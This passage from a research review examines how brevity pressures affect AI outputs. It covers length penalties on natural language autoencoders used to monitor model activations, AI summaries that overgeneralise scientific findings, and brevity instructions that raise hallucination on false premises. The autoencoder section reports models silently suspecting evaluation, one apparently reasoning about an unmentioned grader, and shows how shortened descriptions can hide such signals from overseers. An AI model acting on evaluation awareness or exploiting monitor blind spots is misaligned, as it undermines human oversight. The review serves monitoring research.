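Shortening a text after the verbalizer has written it may lower FVE more than training the verbalizer to write briefly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues altered finished texts and measured the effect on FVE. Paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered FVE only slightly, so most of the information was in the meaning, not the exact wording. Condensing them to two or three sentences lowered FVE substantially. A verbalizer trained under a length penalty can learn which content the reconstructor needs, whereas the model that condensed the finished texts had no such training. But the comparison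 is loose, because two or three sentences is probably a much deeper cut than 40% and the two experiments used different models.

The length-penalty experiment covered one small model, with 250 training steps per setting. Texts were still getting shorter when the runs with the two mild penalties ended, so longer training might shorten them further. Descriptions of larger models' activations may need to include more information, which would leave less to cut. The experiment also used a simpler training program that does not exactly reproduce Anthropic's. But in smaller, earlier tests, syvb had used Anthropic's code to continue training its released NLAs at two penalty values, and the results were fairly similar.

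### What the penalty keeps

Under the penalty, adding a sentence increases the total reward only if it raises the accuracy reward by more than λ times the sentence's length in tokens, regardless of how much an overseer would want to read it. At λ = 0.002, a 20-token sentence has to raise the accuracy reward by more than 0.04.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) also worked with Qwen3-8B. They trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the input, with no description, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. One of their NLAs reached about 0.8 with full descriptions. Copying those 12 tokens could therefore earn most of the available reward, even though an overseer who has the transcript can already read them.

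Mentioning a sign that the model suspects it is being tested may improve a description's score too little to justify the added length. As syvb observed, such signs could be a small part of the activation even if they are a large part of what people care about. If one accounts for 1% of the variance, a description that omits it could still score 0.99, and the loss would fit within the 0.015 drop at λ = 0.002. Even the slight gain at λ = 0.001 doesn't rule out such a loss, because other parts of the description may have improved by more. FVE is also an average over many activations, so content that rarely occurs barely affects it.

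This kind of omission could distort a safety measurement. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the model suspected it was being tested. They took 50 random tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any of the 50 NLA texts mentioned an evaluation. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten, the model never voiced the suspicion in its own output. If a length penalty removed some of the mentions, the flagged share would fall even if the model under study hadn't changed. An overseer comparing the new figure with last month's might conclude that the model had become less suspicious, as the overseer in the coding-agent example misread silence after the mention rate *m* fell.

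Texts can also lose useful content when training doesn't penalise each token. Bazzani and Mossing capped texts at 150 tokens and tested them throughout 500 rounds of training. In one test, the model answered maths problems without written working, and the text had to name a plausible method it had used. In another, the text had to reveal the period when a passage of prose was written. Scores on both rose quickly over the first 100 rounds and then declined, even though reconstruction kept improving. They suggest that details useful for reconstruction may have displaced details useful for auditing. In another test, however, the texts got better for most of training at revealing a secret word that researchers had trained the model to withhold.

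Some qualifiers may not increase the reward at all. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) shows that two texts can imply different sets of possible activations and still get the same reward, because the reconstructor has to give a single best guess. Suppose one text implies that a number in the activation is either −1 or +1, with equal chances, and another implies that it is equally likely to be anywhere between −1.73 and +1.73. In both cases, the best guess is 0 and the expected squared error is about 1. Words that distinguish the two cases don't reduce this error, so a length penalty rewards the verbalizer for leaving them out.

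### False claims

NLA texts contain many false statements, and syvb suggests that a mild length penalty might remove some of them. An experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gives this some support. They deleted claims one at a time and found that removing a true claim generally worsened the reconstruction more than removing a false one. If true and false claims are about equally long, a per-token penalty should therefore remove more of the false ones.

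The pattern was noisy, though, and false claims related to the subject helped the reconstruction more than unrelated ones did. For a text about Korean historical records, one NLA produced the false claim that the text cited a particular chronicle. A length penalty would be less likely to remove such errors than irrelevant ones, and they are also harder for readers to notice.

More training doesn't seem to solve the problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat, and Chen found that unsupported details increased. Chen's alternative method, Flow-NLA, rewards a text for describing the whole distribution of activations compatible with it. In three families of open models, the method slowed the growth in unsupported details and kept the gains in usefulness.

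Researchers can also reward accuracy directly, but this may make the texts vague. Bazzani and Mossing penalized false claims throughout training and got fewer of them, largely because the texts contained less detail. One input was a notice about a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as prizes. The ordinary NLA wrongly named Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The one trained for accuracy described an "academic event or presentation announcement" in a "likely university setting". Its text was no shorter, so the reward for accuracy, not a lack of room, caused this loss of detail. When Bazzani and Mossing then added a reward for accuracy only in a final 50 rounds, claims became substantially more accurate, and vagueness rose only from 3.2 to 3.6 on an AI judge's scale.

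### Text ordered from coarse to fine

To avoid settling on one length, commenters on the length-penalty experiment proposed training a series of NLAs with weaker and weaker penalties, starting each from the one before. Each might learn to write what its predecessor wrote, then add the next most important details. The text would then run from coarse to fine, so a reader could stop anywhere and still have a reasonable short description.

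Another proposal was to borrow the training method described in *matryoshka sparse autoencoders*. The method reconstructs the input from several opening portions of the feature list, each a different length, so the early features have to work without the later ones. For an NLA, training might score the reconstruction after the first 10 tokens, after the first 40 and after the whole text. This would reward the verbalizer for putting the most informative content first.

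One problem the method addresses in sparse autoencoders is absorption, in which a general feature stops activating on cases that a more specific feature covers. For example, a feature for female words may fail to activate on "Lily". *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs* reports much less absorption but somewhat worse reconstruction, and mixed results on automated interpretability tests. syvb has released collections of models called "Matryoshka NLA", so work on the text version has begun.

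A coarse-to-fine text would make a length limit less arbitrary, but its order would still depend on what helps reconstruction. If a sign of suspicion contributes little to reconstruction, it will come near the end, where a hurried overseer is least likely to see it. *some observations about nla explanations* suggests describing more features within the token limit, with fewer words for each. According to that post, texts from open-model NLAs mostly describe surface properties of the input. Shorter entries would leave room for other content, but the verbalizer would still need a training incentive to include what overseers care about.

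### Use in monitoring

Anthropic already uses NLAs to audit its models. According to Bazzani and Mossing, researchers used them during the training of Claude Opus 4.8 to find cases where the model appeared to reason about a grader that was not mentioned in the prompt or in its own output.

Lindsey (December 2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* why Anthropic's interpretability team was giving more attention to this kind of work. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only their output may miss problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Lindsey writes that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy techniques for monitoring activations directly.

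The best argument for shorter texts in monitoring may be that they take less compute to generate. Anthropic's NLAs write about 500 tokens for every activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Describing only a sample of the tokens can miss things. On the blackmail test, NLA texts revealed suspicion less often than the model's own writing did, apparently because the 50 tokens sampled were a small part of a long response. Describing more tokens might not have fixed this completely, since even the texts for tokens next to an open statement of suspicion did not mention it. But it would also help overseers judge which claims to trust, because claims that recur across several tokens are more likely to be true.

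If writing the texts takes most of the compute, making them 40% shorter would let a monitor cover about 83 tokens with the compute needed for 50 at full length. Suppose each full-length text from a suspicious transcript has an independent 4% chance of mentioning the suspicion. Then 50 texts have an 87% chance of including at least one mention. The 83 shorter texts would have the same chance if each had only a 2.4% chance of mentioning it. In this hypothetical case, the monitor would catch more suspicious transcripts with shorter texts unless shortening removed more than about 40% of the mentions. No published experiment appears to have measured what share of mentions shortening removes.

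## AI summaries of research papers

Anyone can check a summary of a research paper against the original text, unlike an explanation of an activation. Papers are a useful test because their conclusions depend on qualifiers, such as which patients a drug worked in, at what dose, and for how many weeks. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with their sources to check whether the summaries stated broader conclusions.

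### Three kinds of overgeneralisation

Most of the summaries (4,300) were of abstracts, and the other 600 were of full medical articles. Peters and Chin-Yee took 100 abstracts from four medical journals, including *The Lancet*, and 100 from four general science journals, including *Nature*. They tested four models that were widely used when the study began in January 2024, and six newer ones in March 2025.

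The researchers used three prompts. In the simple prompt, they asked for a summary. In the systematic prompt, they told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, a phrase that had improved answers in an earlier study. In the accuracy prompt, they told it not to introduce any inaccuracies.

Two coders then looked for three kinds of broad claim in each source and each summary. These examples come from an invented trial of a sleeping pill:

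| Kind of broad claim | Source | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | "62% of the patients slept longer on the drug." | "The drug helps people with insomnia sleep longer." |
| Present tense | "Most patients slept longer on the drug." | "Most patients sleep longer on the drug." |
| Action-guiding | "Patients who took the drug slept longer." | "Doctors should offer the drug to people with insomnia." |

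A *generic* is a present-tense statement about a whole category that doesn't specify how much of the category it covers, as "some" or "62%" would. A past-tense claim describes the people in the study, and putting it in the present tense extends it to other people and times. An action-guiding claim turns a finding into advice.

A text counted as generalised if its results included at least one such claim, and otherwise as restricted. A third coder checked 100 of the texts without knowing which were summaries, and mostly agreed with the first two (kappa between 0.79 and 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement). None of the coders had to decide whether a broad claim was justified, because each summary was judged against its source. A summary could therefore fail by making a true claim that was broader than those in its source.

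### Differences between models and prompts

Twenty of the 100 medical abstracts already contained a broad conclusion. The table shows how many summaries of those abstracts contained one. Peters and Chin-Yee did not try the accuracy prompt on every model.

| Model | Simple prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
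| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 2 | 19 | – |

The study's best-known result is that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 overgeneralised in 26–73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. These percentages subtract the 20 abstracts whose conclusions were already broad but still include them in the total, so they understate how often a model broadened a restricted conclusion. With the accuracy prompt, LLaMA 3.3 did so for 73 of the 80 abstracts with restricted conclusions, or 91%.

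The problem was largely confined to medicine, because most of the other abstracts already contained a broad conclusion. By the same criteria, 88 of the 100 abstracts from the general science journals did, and the number rose only to 91 in GPT-4 Turbo's summaries. AI researchers also draw broad conclusions, and *Frontier Lag* (2026) estimates that 52.5% of abstracts in papers evaluating AI systems generalise from the model tested to "AI" as a whole.

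Peters and Chin-Yee found that newer models tended to overgeneralise more, except for ChatGPT-4.5. They recommend Claude for summarising science because none of the three Claude models differed significantly from the abstracts. But Claude's count rose with each version, from 19 to 31 to 40, and 40 is almost the same as ChatGPT-4.5's 41, which they treat as a significant increase.

Across all models, asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion compared with the simple prompt (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11–3.26). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio is the odds in one group divided by the odds in another. DeepSeek changed most, from 46 broad summaries to 87, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Peters and Chin-Yee wonder whether the models showed something like "ironic rebound", in which people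 who try not to think of something think of it more, but they did not test this. The step-by-step prompt made no significant difference. Temperature controls how random a model's word choices are, and lowering it from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

### Comparison with human summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries of the 100 full articles with experts' summaries of the same articles, published in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The models' summaries were significantly more likely than the articles to contain broad conclusions, while the experts' summaries were not. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.06–7.70).

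People often read an odds ratio of 4.85 as "five times as many", which is usually wrong. If 40% of the human summaries had contained a broad conclusion, that ratio would mean about 76% of the model summaries did, less than twice as many. The ratio is also an average over very different models. The study's coefficients convert to odds ratios of about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. The comparison included no Claude models, so the models that did best on abstracts could not lower the average.

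*Journal Watch* is also a demanding benchmark, because specialists write it for other specialists. Peters and Chin-Yee point out that press officers, who have reasons to hype a finding, might overgeneralise more. Journalists can lose qualifiers too. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported that, in an analysis of 4,900 summaries, versions of ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek were five times more likely than human experts to oversimplify. But the comparison with experts used 600 summaries, none of them by Llama.

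Other comparisons favour the models. *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* reports that model-written scientific summaries of cancer research were 88.9% faithful to their sources, against 61.6% for plain-language summaries by human experts. The two sets covered different papers for different readers, and the test checked for unsupported facts, not the scope of conclusions. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) adds that human writers often deliberately include outside information for context, and that tests which count this as fabrication are unfair to them. A model could therefore get nearly every fact right and beat a human on that measure, yet still broaden a conclusion by changing "was" to "is".

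### Did brevity cause the loss?

Peters and Chin-Yee did not vary the length of the summaries. They describe their prompts as asking for systematic, detailed and faithful summaries, and their analysis adjusted for prompt, temperature and repeated testing but not for length. Their results show which qualifiers summaries lose, but testing whether a length limit causes the loss would require an experiment that varies the limit.

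Their published examples give some hints, though. In one, shortening looks like a plausible cause. An abstract concluded that dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, was better than placebo at controlling blood sugar in young people with type 2 diabetes. It gave the two weekly doses, the length of the trial (26 weeks) and patients' other treatments, and noted that the drug had no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 cut this from 43 words to 18, dropping all those details and calling dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group. But a need to save space can't explain why the model added "safe", which was not in the original sentence.

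In other examples the broader version is longer. One abstract reported in 23 words that bariatric surgery "was associated with" less cancer among adults with obesity, compared with no surgery. DeepSeek used 27 words, kept both the patients and the comparison, and overgeneralised only by changing "was" to "is". Another abstract said in 17 words that its results supported the Mediterranean diet for secondary prevention (in people who already have the disease). Claude 3.5 Sonnet used 24 words to suggest that the diet "should be considered as a preferred dietary approach" for patients with cardiovascular disease.

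A length limit probably affects the three kinds of overgeneralisation differently. Dropping a percentage or a dose saves space, and the most common change in the study was from a quantified claim to a generic one. Changing the tense saves almost no space. Advice may need more words than the finding it replaces, so a tight limit might even discourage it.

The scoring could also make short summaries look better than they are, because one broad claim is enough to mark a whole text as generalised. If each claim in a summary has an independent 10% chance of being too broad, a summary with two claims has a 19% chance of being marked as generalised, and one with eight has a 57% chance. A length limit that cut the number of claims from eight to two would greatly improve the score without making any claim less likely to be too broad. The accuracy prompt may have backfired partly because it led models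 to write more, but the study doesn't test that.

Peters and Chin-Yee offer three explanations for overgeneralisation that don't involve length. Models may have picked it up from their training texts, since scientists often generalise beyond their evidence. Developers also train models on people's ratings of answers, and raters may prefer an answer that sounds confident and widely applicable to one that is hedged and precise. Peters and Chin-Yee see some support for this in ChatGPT-4.5's relatively good result, since it was a research preview and perhaps less adapted to users' tastes. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a finished product, did just as well on the same abstracts. Finally, later training may have made the models forget some of what they had learned earlier.

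### What a summary is for

In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch objects that whether a summary is mistaken depends on what you think summaries are for. Someone who asks about a trial usually wants to know whether the treatment works, and "it worked in 1,200 people in 2021" only partly answers that. Peters and Chin-Yee accept much of this. They write that some broad claims are warranted and that the public wants to know what results mean for them now. Many of the broad claims they counted also kept a hedge, such as "suggests" or "may".

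They reply that a user who asks only for a summary should get what is in the text, and that the scientists may have had a reason to keep their claims narrow. Peters told Live Science that generalisation can seem harmless or helpful "until you realize it's changed the meaning of the original research".

The bariatric and dulaglutide examples show why neither side is right about every case. A doctor is unlikely to treat a patient differently because a summary says surgery "is" rather than "was" associated with less cancer. But a doctor who reads that dulaglutide is effective and safe, without learning that the trial lasted 26 weeks, lacks information that could matter to a patient who will take it for years. The study counts both summaries as the same error, so its percentages are a better guide to how faithfully models copy the scope of a claim than to how often they would mislead someone.

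### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the coding on newer models. In the closest test, which used clinical notes, Du, Lu and Qu (*Possible or Definite?*, 2026) gave 1,200 hospital documents to Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The documents contained 9,184 phrases that qualify a medical finding, such as "possible pneumonia". In one task, each model wrote a concise summary for the next clinician. Half the time, the prompt also included an instruction to preserve uncertain statements and not turn them into definite ones.

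With the ordinary prompt, the three summarisers mentioned about half of the findings. When they did mention one, they kept the original degree of certainty only 43–46% of the time, and 38–42% of the time they removed the qualifying words and stated the finding as definite. Multiplying these rates together shows what happened to all the qualified findings in the source. For Claude Haiku 4.5:

| Outcome | Ordinary prompt | Told to preserve uncertainty |
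|---|---|---|
| Finding left out | 45% | 32% |
| Same degree of certainty | 24% | 42% |
| Stated as definite | 23% | 17% |
| Other | 8% | 9% |

An instruction helped here, unlike in Peters and Chin-Yee's study, perhaps because it named the qualifiers to keep, while their "do not introduce any inaccuracies" didn't specify what counts as an inaccuracy. Even so, the best result preserved the degree of certainty in only 63% of the findings that the summary mentioned.

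These figures may overstate the loss. Du and colleagues matched phrases automatically, and a manual check found that the software correctly identified phrases in the source 82% of the time. About a third of the phrases were denials, such as "no evidence of". Dropping only those words would reverse the meaning, and a model is unlikely to do that very often, so the software may have counted some faithful paraphrases as losses.

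When the same models rewrote the documents in plain language for patients, they kept the degree of certainty less often, in 34–39% of the findings they mentioned. That prompt asked for simpler text, whereas the one for clinicians asked for a concise summary. If brevity were the main cause of lost certainty information, the concise summaries should have done worse.

*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) had models answer questions about papers on microbes and cancer. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro distorted nothing in 75 answers, but they left things out, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so the most of the four models tested. An overseer could trust what those answers said but could not assume they were complete. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), summaries of Japanese YouTube videos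 lost many of the speakers' conversational hedges, but formal expressions of uncertainty became slightly more frequent. Losing the conversational hedges may matter less, since people also hesitate when they are only looking for a word.

### How readers interpret generics

In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, mostly psychologists and biomedical researchers, about how they interpret broad claims. They put the same questions to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, in 50 sets of chats each.

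Generics are easy to misunderstand. Clelland and Haigh (2025), in *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research*, explain that a single caesarean disproves the statement that all women give birth vaginally, whereas a generic can be true despite exceptions. People also need very little evidence to accept a generic as true, yet students in earlier experiments took generics to cover almost every member of a category. So a writer may feel justified in writing "statins reduce cardiovascular events" on evidence that would not support the reader's interpretation.

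The survey used 18 one-sentence conclusions from recent papers, each in three versions. One made a general claim in the present tense ("statins reduce…"), one was in the past tense ("statins reduced…"), and one was hedged with "might" or "the study suggests that". Each participant saw every conclusion once, in a randomly chosen version. They rated each conclusion from 1 to 5 on how widely it applied (from only the people studied to all people), how credible it was, and how likely they were to read more about it, share it or use it.

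Overall, on a five-point scale, participants judged generics to apply modestly more widely than past-tense claims (by 0.36 points) and hedged claims (by 0.30). They also found past-tense claims slightly more credible than generics (by 0.05 points), so a writer can narrow a claim by using the past tense without losing the reader's trust. Hedged claims were less credible, by 0.14 points.

Groups differed too. The table gives the differences that Peters and colleagues report between each group's ratings and those of laypeople:

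| Group | How widely the claim applies | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

Experts in other fields did not differ significantly from laypeople, though there were few of them. This suggests that the psychologists and biomedical researchers were cautious because they knew their own fields, rather than because of scientific training in general. A scientist could therefore write a generic and mean it narrowly, and both a layperson and a model could read it more broadly.

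The models' ratings may help explain why models write so many generics, though Peters and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are not beliefs. When asked how best to report a significant finding with a medium effect, ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic in 52% of its chats. Among people who expressed a preference, only 6% chose the generic, while 64% chose "this study suggests". DeepSeek chose the generic only 4% of the time, so this tendency isn't common to all models.

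The survey can't show that laypeople were wrong, because it did not establish how widely each finding holds, and some of the 18 conclusions may apply to nearly everyone. Participants also saw isolated sentences, and some may have rated how broad a sentence sounded rather than how broadly they believed the finding applied. No participant read a model's summary and then made a decision, so it is still an inference that the summaries Peters and Chin-Yee coded mislead readers.

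The results cast doubt on Peters and Chin-Yee's suggestion that developers could adjust users' prompts behind the scenes so that models report findings in the past tense. This change would suit a tight length limit because it adds almost nothing to a sentence. But when a claim changed from a generic to the past tense, psychologists lowered their rating of how widely it applied by 0.49 points more than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers by 0.24 points more. Laypeople still read past-tense claims broadly, and Clelland and Haigh had found no difference between the two wordings among laypeople. The past tense would therefore help most when readers know the field, and would probably help less when an overseer relies on a summary because the subject is unfamiliar.

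## Instructions to answer briefly

Some researchers, unlike Peters and Chin-Yee, have kept the question or document the same and changed only the length they asked for. The best-known result comes from Giskard, a Paris-based AI testing firm (Quinn, *Why Asking AI for Short Answers Could be a Big Mistake*), which announced in April 2025 that most leading models became more likely to repeat falsehoods when told to be concise. Giskard has a commercial interest in such findings because it sells AI testing, but it has published its method and part of its data.

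### How Giskard built the test

The result comes from Phare, a benchmark that Giskard developed with support from Google DeepMind, the European Union and the French public bank Bpifrance. To build the questions, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) collected false stories from satirical websites such as The Onion and from joke posts on forums. A language model turned each story into a question, software removed questions that needed long answers, and people reviewed the rest. One question asked which country planned to send elite units to secure French institutions if the Rassemblement National, a political party, won the elections. There was no such plan, but one model named Italy and described a confidential agreement between the French president and the Italian prime minister.

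The researchers then combined the questions with different instructions. Some were neutral, such as "Your task is to answer questions asked by the user", and others asked for an answer that was brief, concise or "in a few words". The public part of the test has 430 neutral prompts and 446 that ask for brevity, in English, French and Spanish.

On this test, *hallucination resistance* is the share of answers that do not present the false story as fact. Three language models judge each answer, and the majority decides. The standard is lenient, because a model passes if it says only that it isn't aware of the event. Some questions are reasonable and only the satirical answer is false, as when a joke article names yoga as the second leading cause of death in the United States. Any other answer to such a question passes, even if it is wrong.

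### The drop under brief instructions

Of the 17 models tested, 11 did significantly worse with the brief instructions, including all three Claude models and GPT-4o. The other six, among them GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B, showed no significant difference. Dora (2025), in Giskard's announcement *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, put the largest drop at 20%. Giskard showed the individual scores in a chart, and press coverage reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 84% to 64% and GPT-4o from 74% to 63%, so the 20% refers to percentage points. Gemini 1.5 Pro therefore repeated the falsehood in 36% of its answers instead of 16%, more than twice as often.

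Language models used as judges tend to prefer longer answers, and this preference alone could have caused the drop. Le Jeune and colleagues therefore manually checked 50 verdicts on brief answers and 50 on neutral ones, and found three errors in each group. A sample that small could miss a bias of a few points, but probably not a 20-point bias.

The wording of the instructions is harder to rule out as a cause. In the English version, three of the four brief instructions told the model that it "must" answer, but only one of the four neutral ones did. Some of the drop may therefore come from pressure to answer at all.

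### Why a false premise favours a false answer

Dora suggests that good rebuttals need more words than the errors they correct. If a user writes "Briefly tell me why Japan won WWII", a model can accept the premise in three words: "Superior naval power." A proper correction takes 22: "Japan didn't win. It surrendered in August 1945, after the United States dropped two atomic bombs and the Soviet Union declared war." A tight limit leaves room for the false answer but not the correction.

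Lack of room can't be the whole explanation, because "It didn't" is shorter than "Superior naval power" and would have passed Giskard's test. Dora adds that a model under a limit has to choose between making something up and seeming unhelpful. "It didn't" is true but doesn't give the reason the user asked for, whereas "Superior naval power" looks like a complete answer. Giskard's filter may have made this worse by removing questions with lengthy answers, which left those that could be given a short false answer. Giskard did not test its explanation. It could be tested by adding "if the question is mistaken, just say so" to the instruction to answer briefly. If the drop disappeared, lack of room would not be the main cause.

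False premises lead models into errors even without a length limit. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested one small model, Minerva-7B, on 25 facts, presenting a falsehood about each in five ways. The model accepted falsehoods built into a question about something else, as in "how many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?", but not when the prompt stated the falsehood openly and then asked for the truth. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) varied how strongly a question assumed a false claim, from 0 to 4. The accuracy of GPT-OSS 20B, an open model, fell from 73% at level 0 to 16% at level 4. With a medium amount of reasoning, it fell from 79% to 30%, so reasoning helped but didn't prevent the decline.

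An overseer can easily ask a question with a false premise by accident. Suppose an agent moved some backup files, and an overseer who can't find them asks a model that has read the log, "Briefly, why did the agent delete the backups?" The reply "To free disk space" confirms a deletion that never happened. This differs from an omission such as "212 tests passed", which is true but incomplete. An overseer who knows about a word limit can allow for missing exceptions, but knowing about the limit won't help her guess that the agent deleted nothing.

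### Later models

Giskard's scores are for models from 2024 and early 2025. *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a Russian news report by Губайловский, describes a Stanford study of how quickly such findings go out of date. Almost half of the weaknesses that papers had reported in language models disappeared, on average 16 months after the first report. But three got worse, including the tendency to flatter and agree with users, which is similar to the tendency to accept a false premise.

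In December 2025, *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025) reported the results of Giskard's second round of tests. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet resisted hallucination little or no better than GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Reasoning models were better at rejecting false claims that a user stated openly, but no better at handling leading questions or subtle false premises. It is therefore plausible that instructions to answer briefly still did harm at the end of 2025. But the announcement did not compare these with neutral instructions, and nobody appears to have published that comparison for models released in 2026.

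False premises are still a problem. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) tested four models of varying ability on altered maths problems, and all four had trouble with questions with an impossible premise.

### Cases where shorter answers are more accurate

When the question has no false premise, a short answer can be more accurate than a long one. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, changing only the number of words they requested. They split each text into individual facts and had a language model check each one against Wikipedia, then against Google results if Wikipedia didn't support it. This procedure agreed with human checkers 89% of the time.

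| Requested length | Biographies: facts supported | Other subjects: facts supported |
|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 94.5% | 98.1% |
| 500 words | 90.5% | 96.9% |

These are shares of the facts in each text, so the shorter texts didn't do better merely by making fewer claims. Zhao and colleagues tested whether early errors led to later ones by putting a mistake, such as a wrong date of birth, into the first sentence of each biography. The rest of the text was about as accurate as before. They also found that accuracy fell more when the model kept writing about one subject than when it moved between several. They conclude that the model uses its most reliable knowledge first and has to use less reliable details as the text gets longer.

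This also suggests why the result differs from Giskard's. A model asked for a short biography can choose the facts it knows best, but a model asked to explain Japan's victory has no true explanation to give.

Longer biographies still contained much more information. If every 100 words contain ten facts, a 100-word biography has about 9.5 true facts and 0.5 false ones, and a 500-word biography has about 45 true and 5 false. The better length depends on whether the overseer needs every statement to be right or needs a particular detail to be included.

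*Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* found a similar pattern in summaries, where the model has the source in front of it.

That 2025 paper divided each summary into fifths and found that the last fifth was usually the least faithful to the source. In its longest Wikipedia setting, the faithfulness score fell from 0.80 in the first fifth to 0.63 in the last. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) likewise found that answers containing fabrications tend to be longer than sound ones, though harder questions might cause both the extra length and the fabrications.

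Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, reports a much larger benefit. Limiting answers to 50 words in maths and 10 in reading comprehension raised the accuracy of large models from 40% to about 66%. But Hakim tested this on only 115 of 1,485 benchmark problems, chosen because small models had beaten large ones on them. Since the large models had done unusually badly on these problems, almost any change of prompt might have helped them. On BoolQ, where a model has to combine information from across a passage, the limits left the large models slightly further behind the small ones.

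### A 50-word limit on summaries

In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models*, Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed (2026) had models summarise 100 Arabic articles, first without a length limit and then in at most 50 words. Five language models judged whether each summary was accurate. The share of "inaccurate" verdicts fell from 7.20% to 5.04% with the limit, which the researchers describe as a 30% reduction in unfaithfulness.

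The detailed results give less support to that conclusion. Five models wrote summaries under both conditions, so each judge gave 500 verdicts on their work with no limit and 500 with the limit. These are the numbers of "inaccurate" verdicts:

| Judge | No limit | 50-word limit |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B | 67 | 11 |
| Jais-70B | 89 | 91 |
| ALLaM | 16 | 16 |
| Claude | 6 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 5 |

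The whole net improvement comes from Llama-70B. The other four judges together gave 115 "inaccurate" verdicts without the limit and 115 with it. Llama-70B may have detected real errors that the others missed, or it may have been harsher on long summaries. Either way, the experiment is better evidence that a 50-word limit did not reduce accuracy than that it increased accuracy.

Alotaibi and colleagues acknowledge that a shorter summary has fewer places for errors, and that they did not test how useful the short summaries were. They asked model judges what share of an article's claims its summary preserved, but the judges' average estimates ranged from 14% to 80%. A summary that dropped every exception could still have counted as accurate if what remained was true.

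### What happens to qualifiers

An experiment is still needed in which one model summarises the same documents at several lengths and researchers count how often each surviving claim keeps its qualifier. Comparing different models can't replace it because each model writes summaries of a different length, as *FaithBench* (2024) points out. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) comes close, since it set explicit target lengths for summaries and measured how many of the original facts a reader could still recover. The paper argues that exceptions and edge cases are among the first details to be lost, but overall recall of facts can't show whether they are lost sooner than the rest.

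*When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026), in which language models condensed financial documents to a fixed length, provides better evidence that models cut qualifiers first. Context, such as caveats, comparisons and offsetting factors, made up 25% of the section of a quarterly report where managers discuss results, but only 9% of the summaries. If the models added nothing, they were only about 30% as likely to keep context as other content. A summary could therefore report the headline figures correctly and still leave out what a reader needs to interpret them.

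How a text is shortened also matters. Summaries of the Japanese YouTube videos lost hedges, but *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* found no significant change with another method, which it calls screening.

*Telegraph English* (2026) rewrites documents in a terse symbolic notation, at an average of 59% of their original length. GPT-4.1-nano then answered 4,081 questions about details in the texts, using each version. It got 187 (4.6%) right from the original but wrong from the short version, so most details survived. The failures tended to involve dates, units and conditions, and came from texts compressed somewhat more than average. In one legal document, "no later than 30 calendar days after receipt of written notice" became `DEADLINE=30D-AFTER-NOTICE`, which omits "calendar", so a reader can't tell whether weekends count.

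Losing context can also change a decision. In the financial study, a language model made one decision from each full document and another from its summary. Where the two differed, the researchers added omitted facts back to the summary and had the model decide again. For transcripts of earnings calls, adding context restored the full-document decision in 33% of cases, while adding the same number of other facts restored it in 19–27%. The gap was wider for the quarterly reports. Extra length alone therefore doesn't explain the difference. Because a model made the decisions, the experiment doesn't show how often a human reader would have changed their mind.

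## Reasoning that is trained or prompted to be shorter

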